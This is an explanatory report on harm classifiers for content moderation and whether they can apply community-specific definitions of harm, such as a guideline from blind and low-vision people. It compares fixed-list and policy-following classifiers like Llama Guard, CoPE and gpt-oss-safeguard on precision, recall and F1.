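# Adapting harm classifiers to community-specific definitions of harm

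## What harm classifiers do and where their definitions come from

A harm classifier is a model that outputs a judgement on whether a piece of content, such as a post or an AI-generated image, is harmful under some definition. Social media platforms run classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on users' prompts and their models' outputs. Most harm classifiers apply a generic policy, meaning one definition of harm for every user, usually a fixed list of categories such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Researchers have begun to ask whether a classifier could instead apply a particular community's definition, such as that of blind people, a religious minority or the members of an online forum.

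General-purpose classifiers can pass an image that is harmful under a community's definition. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generated from a request for a visually impaired person cutting leather alongside colleagues in a workshop. The person has a bandana over their eyes, like a blindfold. General-purpose classifiers passed this image and every other image in the same collection. Yet it breaks the guideline (the written form of a community definition) that the researchers drew up for blind and low-vision people and refined with disability organisations. That guideline prohibits blindfolds, virtual-reality headsets and other out-of-context eye coverings, except in sport. Blind people do not work with their eyes covered, but image generators repeatedly depict them that way.

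The picture does representational harm, meaning that it depicts a group falsely or demeaningly, even though it contains no threat, insult or nudity. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly, for language models. Under this definition, a system causes representational harm when its output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. It can do this by stereotyping, demeaning or erasure. Stereotyping, which can be flattering, treats the members of a group as alike and treats the shared trait as a mark of really belonging to it. Demeaning sets a group apart and lowers its standing, without claiming that a trait marks who really belongs. Erasure disregards differences that matter, as when a sentence denies that bisexuality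 exists.

For pictures, *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) uses a list of five types. It has counterparts to those three and adds two more: denying people the chance to identify themselves, and presenting a link between a visual trait and a social group as natural. The bandana arguably belongs under the last type, since it makes covered eyes look like a natural sign of blindness. A classifier for violence and nudity has no category for this harm.

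### From a policy to an action

A platform's definition of harm starts as a document, which is often long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky (a social network with an open architecture), 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. They divide such a policy into labels (what to look for), a rationale (why the platform cares) and enforcement details, which set the scope of each label and its exceptions. The enforcement details take up 21,288 of the words in Meta's policy.

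*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a harm classifier. Human annotators read the policy and label a set of content according to it, and engineers train a model on those labels to classify new content. The model is trained only on the annotators' interpretation of the policy, including their disagreements and mistakes.

What happens to a flagged item usually depends on a score, which can represent the classifier's confidence or the severity of the harm. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how large platforms use this score to sort content, with some items going to automatic action and others to human reviewers. A platform can remove a post or restrict it, for instance by hiding it behind a warning. Suppose a platform removes any post that scores above 0.95, sends posts between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leaves the rest alone. These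 thresholds are part of its working definition of harm. If it lowers the upper one to 0.8, it will remove more posts even though its written policy hasn't changed. According to *CoPE*, platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion because they want thousands of people to decide similar cases the same way.

On Bluesky, software from an outside supplier, Hive, applies the labels for sexual content, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found the self-harm label on posts with an image of the scars of slavery, which users had shared to protest the erasure of that history. The scars resembled what the label covers, and the software apparently did not account for why users had posted the image.

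### Where a definition can enter

A community can add its own definition at three points in this path: the written policy, the examples in the prompt and the training labels.

Large language models made the first of these practical. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, describe the simplest method, which is to write a policy document and supply it as a prompt together with the text to classify. A model built for this use is called a policy-following classifier, and it applies whatever policy comes with each item without retraining. Its use is zero-shot when it has only the instructions, with no examples and no training for the task. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains the method's advantage, which is that a moderator can change the rules by editing a sentence, but warns that the method is not stable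 enough by itself. Other layers of instructions take priority over the community's prompt, and a user can plant text in a post that interferes with the model's instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announced a policy-following classifier with downloadable weights, recommends this kind of model where the subject is highly nuanced, where developers have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk, and where speed matters less than explainable labels.

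In-context examples are labelled items placed in the prompt, usually alongside the instructions. A prompt for the blind guideline might include a picture of a person with covered eyes marked "unsafe" and one of a person using a white cane marked "safe". The picture to be judged would follow. The examples don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so they affect only the request that contains them. Majumdar and colleagues compare written instructions to civil law, which relies on codified rules, and examples to common law, which relies on earlier rulings.

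Examples suit people who can recognise a bad case but cannot easily state the rule. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, encountered this problem when planning how to ask disability organisations what good representation meant to them. In early trials, the researchers' own colleagues gave abstract answers such as "independence" or "diversity" without making clear how either would look in a picture. The team therefore asked each organisation's representative to choose about ten photographs first and then explain the choices.

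Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples. This changes the model's parameters, so the definition of harm reflected in the labels stays in the model after the examples are gone. If a community later changes its definition, it may have to train the model again.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In a layer whose parameters form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning may adjust all of them, about 16.8 million. LoRA instead adds to the grid the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and trains only the 65,536 numbers in those two, about 0.4% of the original. Because it trains so few numbers, LoRA needs less memory and can work with small datasets. Xu and colleagues used 90 labelled images for the blind guideline and 40 for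 a guideline on dwarfism.

### What counts as a community, and what does not

The word "community" covers at least three sorts of group, and their claims to define harm rest on different grounds.

Identity groups share a trait such as ethnicity, religion or disability, and their claim to define harm rests on being the people the content depicts or attacks. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues object that toxicity classifiers usually train on annotations that merge many people's views into a single label. This erases meanings that depend on the group, such as those of reclaimed words, which members use among themselves but others use as slurs.

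An online community's rules get their authority from the people who run it and take part in it. Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky all give their users some control over standards. On most of Reddit, for instance, calling someone "autistic" is an insult and draws censure, while members of the forum r/wallstreetbets use the word for themselves.

Groups with specialist knowledge claim authority from training or long work with a subject. For example, the five people who labelled the disability images for Xu and colleagues are researchers with long-standing ties to the disability organisations. The team chose them partly to spare community members from seeing hundreds of offensive pictures. An expert label is a judgement on one item by someone chosen for knowledge of the community or its rules, so it does not always come from a community member.

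It is hard to say who belongs to an identity group. Thieme and colleagues worked through three organisations, one for blind learners in Kenya, one for Kenyans of short stature and one for people with dwarfism in the United States, because an organisation has a defined membership and ways of settling disputes. They did not assume that blind people in Kenya and in the United States would want the same things shown, or even use the same devices. They were also a little surprised by who the organisations included. The representative of the Kenyan blind organisation counted sighted teachers and students as part of its community, and many members of the American dwarfism organisation are relatives of average height. In practice, a definition of what blind people consider harmful is one agreed by an organisation that speaks for some of them.

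That agreement also separates a community definition from one person's taste. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 blind and low-vision participants, all living in the city, discussed which pictures should represent them. Some feared that scenes of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that leaving such scenes out would marginalise rural members. The organisation's representative proposed consulting the rural members and looking for a compromise, and later added farming to the themes after meeting blind farmers on visits to the countryside. The result was a negotiated position on how to appear to outsiders, which need not match what any one participant would have chosen alone.

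An individual label reflects more than the community's view. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic*, point out that people's safety judgements involve personal, social and cultural perceptions of harm, while developers often rely on preset lists. One response is to let each person set their own filter. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues for personalised treatment of content because centralised moderation rests on the doubtful premise that harm has one common boundary which a platform can apply uniformly. A community definition gives up the single boundary for everyone but keeps a shared one within the group, so members have to argue about where it lies, whereas someone who mutes pictures of spiders for themselves doesn't have to persuade anyone.

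The law sets duties that a platform must meet whatever any community thinks, so a forum cannot make illegal content acceptable by writing a rule that permits it. Willner and Chakrabarti note that almost all platforms moderate well beyond what the law requires, if only to keep out spam. Community definitions apply mostly to this voluntary moderation. The picture of the leatherworker is lawful, for example, so a platform that declines to show it is choosing whose standard to apply.

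### How to score a classifier

Three numbers recur in almost every experiment on this subject. In an invented set of 100 posts, a community's labellers consider 20 harmful and a classifier flags 25.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

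F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Plain accuracy, the share of items a classifier gets right, is misleading when harm is rare. The classifier in the table is right on 85 posts, but one that flagged nothing would be right on 80. The problem is worse in real traffic. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts according to the platform's policy and found 2.7% unsafe, so a classifier that passed everything would be right 97.3% of the time. On the same posts, Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. It flagged no harmless posts but missed nearly nine in ten harmful ones. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its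 prompt, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it removes them automatically, almost half of its removals will be mistakes, but if a person checks each one first, the extra recall may well be worth the reviewers' time.

All three numbers measure how well the classifier agrees with a particular set of labels. If the labelers do not share the community's definition of harm, a high F1 means only that the classifier has learned the labelers' definition.

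### Four views

Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether a classifier should use a community's own definition of harm, and if so, how. Some think a platform should apply a single general definition to everyone. Others would give the classifier the community's written policy and have it apply that text to each item. Others doubt that a written policy can convey enough of what members know, and would train the classifier on the community's own labels. Still others would preserve the disagreement among members, so that the classifier's output shows how a community divides over an item and not just the majority view.

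## The case for one general definition of harm

Large companies mostly use one general definition of harm. Meta's *The Community Standards apply the same to everyone, everywhere* (2024) explains that the same rules apply to all users and all types of content because Meta's services are global communities. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have covered all of the company's products with a single list of rules since October 2025, although OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners.

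People who defend a single definition of harm may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a common minimum, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material and credible threats, should protect every user whatever any community thinks. The strong claim is that a platform should recognise no other definition of harm. Many critics of generic policies accept the weak claim. Xu and colleagues, for instance, present community-specific detection as an extension of general detection.

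### Fairness to users and speakers

The first argument is equal treatment. A platform that removes an insult when it targets one group but not when it targets another gives the first group a privilege. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, Alkiviadou (2025) uses legal scholar Eugene Volokh's term "censorship envy" for the result, in which people without the protection ask why their neighbours may suppress speech they dislike, and the rules lose legitimacy. Alkiviadou wants platforms to adopt one global benchmark for hate speech, Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

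That benchmark could itself provoke envy, since it omits gender and sexual orientation, as Alkiviadou acknowledges, and it also omits disability. A rule can apply to everyone and still protect people unequally, because its categories reflect the harms its writers had in mind. For example, a ban on threats protects blind and sighted people alike, but it doesn't stop image generators from routinely drawing blind people in blindfolds. A platform could also treat users equally by giving every community the same procedure for adding a rule.

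Speakers need to know in advance what a platform will remove. Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, a UN study of online speech regulation, explains that human rights law requires states to make speech restrictions public and to separate lawful from unlawful expression with "sufficient precision". Kaye urges companies to follow human rights standards too, though the principles that would apply to them are not binding. Someone who posts to a worldwide audience can learn one policy, but not the policy of every group that might see the post or appear in it. Central rules can also settle what words mean. Monika Bickert, then a policy executive at Facebook, told reporters that the company was publishing its detailed definitions because people in the same room often define terms like "bullying" or "threat" differently (Fortune, *Facebook tries to bring more transparency to opaque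 set of guidelines*, 2018).

A single policy isn't always predictable, though. Meta's is now more than 26,000 words long. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023), a study of eight platforms' hate speech rules that Alkiviadou co-wrote, found many of the rules too vague to meet the standard of precision. A forum with ten short rules above the comment box may give its members better notice. The predictability argument is stronger when a community's rule binds outsiders, who have had no reason to read it.

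Outsiders also have the most to lose if a faction uses "community harm" to silence its opponents. Kaye describes this pattern in national law, where broad bans on blasphemy or "offensive" speech often serve as pretexts for making companies suppress legitimate discussion. Kaye also cites a UN committee's caution that restrictions to protect public morals should not derive from a single tradition, and a community's definition may well derive from one. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) warn that someone could use LlavaGuard, their image classifier with adjustable rules, to suppress content from marginalised groups.

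But a faction can also capture a central policy, and then the damage reaches everyone. Meta revised its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and the digital-rights group EFF drew attention to a passage that allows insulting language in discussions of transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality. Kaye's own complaint about "community" norms is about companies. EFF reports that Kaye wants them to abandon an approach based on "generic and self-serving 'community' needs". Community rules also raise the question of who may speak for the group, but a platform can at least confine those rules to the group's own spaces.

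### How fixed-list classifiers work

The other arguments for a single definition concern the classifiers themselves. Developers train a fixed-list classifier on a set list of harm categories, usually by fine-tuning a language model on labelled content. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's first classifier of this kind, used a sample list because there was "no one standard".

Meta has since switched to a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a 2025 version, lists fourteen categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), privacy, intellectual property, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and the abuse of tools that run code. Meta made the classifier by cutting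 its Llama 4 Scout model down to 12 billion parameters and fine-tuning the result on labelled text and images. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the output is "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories violated.

*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a Google text classifier with six categories, including harassment and profanity. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's image classifier, which has three: sexually explicit, dangerous, and violent or gory. Google generated about 10,000 training images per category, added 120,000 from the web and used its Gemini model to label them. The classifier takes one policy and one image and outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the image breaks the policy. Its score is roughly the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is about 0.75.

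LlavaGuard comes from academic researchers. Its nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. Human annotators labelled images from a research database and web searches. The classifier gives a written reason for each judgement.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories for the company's free moderation service, among them hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts. Seven of the categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. According to OpenAI's guide, an image submitted without text gets a score of 0 for hate, whatever it shows.

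Some of these lists are defaults. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard's prompt. ShieldGemma 2 also accepts a custom policy, although Google fine-tuned it only for its own three policies.

### How well they do on their own categories

Xu and colleagues take an F1 of about 0.9 as the level classifiers reach on general image harms. The figure comes from the larger version of LlavaGuard, which had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.91 on its own test set. Other developers report widely varying results.

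| Classifier | Categories | Result on the developer's own test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (7 billion parameters) | 9 | F1 0.90 | Helff and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 3 | F1 0.89 sexual, 0.94 dangerous, 0.85 violent | *ShieldGemma 2* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | F1 0.61 English text, 0.38 single images | Meta |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 13 | AUPRC 0.64 to 0.95, by category, text only | OpenAI |

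AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all thresholds, so it isn't on the same scale as F1. The F1 scores can't be used to rank the classifiers either, because each developer labelled its own test according to its own policy. Meta leaves competitors out of its results for this reason.

*ShieldGemma 2* does test a competitor, LlavaGuard, and the comparison shows how much scores depend on the test. On Google's images, and with Google's policies in its prompt, LlavaGuard had an F1 of 0.80 for sexual content, 0.86 for dangerous content and 0.57 for violence. It caught every violent image but flagged so many others that its precision was 0.40. About 32% of the images in that test were violent, so a classifier that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.48. Google's images were synthetic, which may explain part of the drop, since Helff and colleagues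 note that LlavaGuard needs more synthetic training data. ShieldGemma 2 also did worse on unfamiliar images. Its F1 for sexual content was 0.64 on an outside collection, even though Google had relabelled that collection to match its own policy.

Precision would fall further in real traffic, where harm is rare. LlavaGuard's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe items in its test. If 2.7% of images were harmful, the share that Majumdar and colleagues found among Bluesky posts, the same error rates would lead LlavaGuard to flag about 25 harmful and 94 harmless images in every 1,000, a precision of 0.21. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a classifier can learn one team's categories, but weaker evidence that it has learned a definition others share. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are also among the classifiers that let through every picture in the disability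 collection.

### Auditing, data and cost

A shared list makes it easier for outsiders to check and compare systems. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) takes its seven categories from the MLCommons list on the grounds that verdicts under an ad hoc list cannot be compared across systems or cited. If a thousand communities each had their own definition, an auditor might have to examine a thousand policies and sets of error rates instead of one.

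The industry doesn't yet have this benefit, as the four lists in the table show. Even a shared list would not guarantee consistent decisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which classifiers of similar accuracy labelled the same content differently because of seemingly minor choices during development. An auditor can check a community definition too, if the community has published a guideline and a set of labelled examples.

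General categories also let developers pool training data. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) merged existing datasets into one collection with 106 fine-grained categories and trained a classifier on it. The classifier's average F1 on prompts was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Pooling probably helped, but the classifier also had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same collection.

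Xu and colleagues object to pooling data for community definitions because what harms one community may be irrelevant to another. Without pooling, each community has little data. Xu and colleagues' training set for the blind guideline had 90 images, compared with well over 100,000 for ShieldGemma 2. This gap may matter less than it seems, because Google's labels came from a model that used written policies and a few examples. A community could have its data labelled the same way if the model understood its guideline.

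Using more definitions can also raise the cost of moderation. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms earn very little on each piece of content and have to check nearly all of it. The smaller version of LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per image on a single data-centre chip. ShieldGemma 2 handles one policy per request, so checking an image against ten policies takes ten requests, although developers can save computation by reusing the part that all ten share. Platforms can also limit the extra work by applying a forum's rules only to that forum's posts, and Chakrabarti and colleagues propose reducing costs with a small policy-following classifier.

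Staff also have to apply the rules. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that platforms need policies they can implement "effectively and consistently". However, it is arguing against government regulation, and it looks favourably on giving users more control over what they see.

### What belongs in the common minimum

Legal duties provide the strongest support for the weak claim. Kaye notes that states regularly require companies to restrict child sexual abuse imagery, direct and credible threats, and incitement to violence. In its hazard categories, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) similarly gives priority to harms that are widely and internationally recognised as illegal or that pose particularly high risks to society.

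Beyond that core, the law differs from place to place. Helff and colleagues give the example of cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. Meta's *Content Restrictions* says that when a government reports content, the company first checks it against its global standards, then considers local law if the content passes. International law doesn't resolve the problem either. Aswad, in *Taking Exception to Assessments of American Exceptionalism*, describes a heated debate over whether platforms should follow UN standards or the First Amendment of the US Constitution. *But Facebook's Not a Country* supports using human rights law but argues that someone must first work out whether and how each provision suits a private company.

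Current generic policies also go well beyond any such minimum. ShieldGemma's list includes profanity and Llama Guard 4's includes erotica, which are both lawful in many countries. The Future of Free Speech found that the average number of protected characteristics in platform policies had more than doubled since 2010. So free-expression scholars who want a narrow common rule are defending a different policy from companies that want a broad one.

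These arguments are not enough to support the strong claim. High costs and scarce data are reasons to add community definitions slowly, or to apply them to fewer items, but they don't show that a platform should refuse them. The better reasons are that outsiders may not know a community's rule, or that a faction may use it against them. The Future of Free Speech outlines an arrangement that would reduce both risks. Third parties would develop their own filters and users would choose among them, but every filter would have to meet human rights standards on hate speech. One person's filter doesn't remove content for anyone else, but for the same reason it does little about representational harm. A blind person who filters out pictures of blindfolded workers can't stop sighted people from seeing them.

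## The case for giving the classifier a written community policy

A common minimum leaves room for communities to add their own definitions of harm, and the simplest way to add one is to write it down. If a model can apply any policy it receives, the community needs only a text that its members agree on and can edit later, not engineers or training data.

OpenAI argued for giving the classifier a written policy when it announced gpt-oss-safeguard. A conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so a new rule requires new labels and new training. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write a policy to find posts about cheating, which none of Llama Guard's fourteen categories covers, or that a review site could write one to catch reviews that look fake.

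Chakrabarti and colleagues expect written policies to help forums on Reddit, Discord and Bluesky, which rarely have the resources for sophisticated moderation. These forums could share one model, each enforce a different standard, and test several wordings of a policy before adopting one. The hard part of the job would move from machine learning to policy writing, which many more people can do. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that the same convenience would help a government that wants to suppress dissent. They propose licences that forbid such uses, but admit that these are difficult to enforce.

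This argument assumes that the model applies the written policy rather than a definition of harm it learned in training, and that the community can put its own definition into words. Most of the experiments test only the first assumption.

### How CoPE learns to follow a policy

A model can do well on an ordinary test without using the policy, because its training data contains many examples of hate speech and it can label most posts correctly from general knowledge. Chakrabarti and colleagues, who published their method in December 2025, tried to remove this shortcut from CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), a policy-following classifier.

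Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label. The same post appears with several policies, and its label changes with the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this contradictory example training. One hate speech policy might prohibit even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. A post that mocks someone's accent could break the first policy but not the second. A model that applies one general definition of hate speech will give the post the same label both times and get one wrong.

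The method works only if the policies are clear. When a policy prohibits "offensive content about protected groups", a model can still fall back on common ideas of offensiveness. The team therefore refined each policy through a procedure it calls binocular labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the draft in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
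3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of posts twice, once under each wording.
4. The team reviews only the posts that received different labels, corrects those labels and revises the policy to remove the ambiguity.
5. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

The team did this for seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (here meaning incivility towards other people in a conversation). For each subject it wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects it then made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This gave about 15 to 25 policies per subject. The team then used LoRA to fine-tune the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The resulting model,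 CoPE, outputs a single 0 or 1 and takes less than 0.2 seconds per item on a data-centre chip.

Meeting the 0.9 threshold is weaker evidence of a clear policy than it seems, because the same tool produced both sets of labels. High agreement shows that SafetyKit treats the two wordings alike, but two people from the community might still read the policy differently.

### What CoPE achieved

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy variations excluded from its training. They compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, and with fixed-list classifiers whose lists included the subject.

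| Subject | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Best fixed-list classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 (ShieldGemma) |
| Hate speech, outside data | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | not reported |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 (ShieldGemma) |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 (ShieldGemma) |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.52 (ShieldGemma) |

Matching GPT-4o is a real achievement for CoPE, which its developers estimate is about 1% of the size of the largest models. But the second row is more important than the first, because it shows that CoPE's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrank to 0.01 on hate speech data that other researchers had collected. The larger gaps all appear on data that the developers labelled under policies they had written.

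Harassment was CoPE's weakest subject. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether this is because the data were inconsistent or because the subject is inherently hard. GPT-4o did far worse, with a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.17.

The lead authors also have a commercial interest in the result because they work at Zentropi, whose *Content Classifiers That Follow Your Policy* presents CoPE as the company's flagship. They tested only American English text and did not check whether CoPE makes more mistakes about some groups than others. No community wrote any of the policies, which are all variations on standard harms.

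An average F1 also doesn't show how often CoPE changes its answer when only the policy changes. Policy-flip benchmarks such as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) are meant to measure this. Another way to check that a model uses the policy text is to test it on invented policy frameworks, as some cases in *SafePyramid* (2026) do, so that it can't rely on what it already knows about law or typical platform rules.

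In May 2026 Zentropi released a larger successor to CoPE that eases some of its limits. It accepts 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough to hold Meta's 26,298-word policy several times over. *CoPE-B-A4B* also describes a companion model for images and video. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, calls the successor a "bring-your-own-policy" classifier.

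### What other developers concede

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before labeling an item. OpenAI fine-tuned the two versions, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model received several policies at once and had to label each item correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was fine-tuned from.

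The test is strict, so a score of 46.3% is better than it sounds. With five policies and independent errors, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. On two older public test sets, the same fine-tuning raised F1 by less than 0.03. The training may help most when a model must distinguish between several policies.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. That advice suits a large platform, but a community with a few hundred members is unlikely to produce that many labels. It needs to know how a written policy compares with a few dozen labels, which OpenAI did not test.

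The model is also slow and expensive. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its own version, Safety Reasoner, examines. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16% of the computing power. This arrangement could defeat the purpose of a community definition. If the fast classifier detects only general harms, it won't flag the picture of the blindfolded leatherworker, and the slower model will never apply the blind guideline to it.

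OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain made-up material, including language that does not reflect the policy it is supposed to apply, so moderators still have to check even plausible explanations against the policy.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much smaller policy-following classifier from the French company Mistral AI. The classifier has 3 billion parameters, accepts text and images, and answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Its developers trained it on about 54 million examples, many of which pair the same content with different questions. A message that encourages someone to set fire to a house while people sleep gets a "yes" for violence and a "no" for a neighbouring category. CoPE's training policies differ in where they draw the boundary of a category, whereas Shieldstral's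 questions are mostly about which category applies. Communities that reject a general policy often object to where it draws the boundary.

On the developers' test of adaptability, Shieldstral had an F1 of 0.913, behind the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.941. Language models wrote and checked the test items, which cover 52 harms such as kidnapping, phishing and animal cruelty. If a classifier can tell kidnapping from assault, it is using the question it was given, but that doesn't show it could apply a forum's unusual rule about insults.

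Calvi and colleagues report that LlavaGuard beat every other classifier, including Shieldstral, on LlavaGuard's own benchmark. Shieldstral's performance also varied by language, with F1 scores on users' prompts of 0.914 in English, 0.779 in Arabic and 0.555 in Indonesian. This matters to any community that would write its policy in its own language.

A comparison from November 2026 agrees with LlavaGuard's result. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) introduces a classifier with 14 categories and an F1 of about 0.89. It beat gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral by more than 0.10, even though its developers gave both of those models its policy. The developers had an advantage because they chose the policy and ran the comparison, but the result fits OpenAI's concession that a classifier built for one definition can beat one that is first given the definition in a prompt.

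### A test on real posts

Majumdar and colleagues ran a more independent test in September 2026. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 Bluesky posts in four sets of 1,000. The sets are a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, which should rarely be harmful.

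The researchers tested general-purpose models with Bluesky's short label descriptions, either alone or with the policy's rationale, its enforcement details, or both. With only the short descriptions, models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding the enforcement details helped most. It roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The team then tested past decisions as an alternative to written rules. The prompt included ten posts per label that Bluesky had already moderated, plus ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best. Examples that closely resembled the post under review worked badly, roughly doubling the share of false alarms on the random set across all models, from 13.6% to 28.7%. Many of these were harmless posts that the models labeled rude.

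Google's Gemini 3.5 did best overall. The table compares it with Bluesky's own system and with the flag-everything baseline, which is the score a classifier would get by calling every post harmful.

| Set | Harmful posts | Flag-everything F1 | Bluesky F1 | Gemini F1, full written policy | Gemini F1, typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Already moderated | 83.7% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
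| Similar but unmoderated | 34.6% | 0.51 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The high scores on moderated posts are weak evidence, since a classifier that flagged every post would score almost as well. Bluesky's score of zero on the similar posts is also uninformative, because the researchers chose posts that Bluesky had not labelled. Gemini's 0.83 on that set is more impressive, because it found most of the harmful posts that Bluesky had missed, with a precision of 0.80. When given the full policy, the leading models flagged none of the posts from verified organisations.

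Gemini did about equally well with rules and with examples, but some other models did worse with examples. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 with the full policy and 0.47 with examples, and the Qwen models, also open-weight, showed a drop too. The prompts with examples also contained the short label descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. The examples carried Bluesky's own labels, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of the labels in the moderated set, so more accurately labeled examples might have done better.

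Examples made Gemma 4 more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for commercial models, largely because they added many posts and images to each prompt. Written rules are also expensive at scale. Applying the full policy to all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $40.68, or about one cent per post. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion posts that Bluesky's users published between March and December 2025 would have cost over $11 million.

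The random set best represents ordinary traffic, but it contained only about 27 harmful posts. Gemini's recall of 0.67 means it caught about 18 of them, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.81. Its lead over Bluesky, whose recall was 0.12, is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 0.60 for rules and 0.59 for examples could come from a single post.

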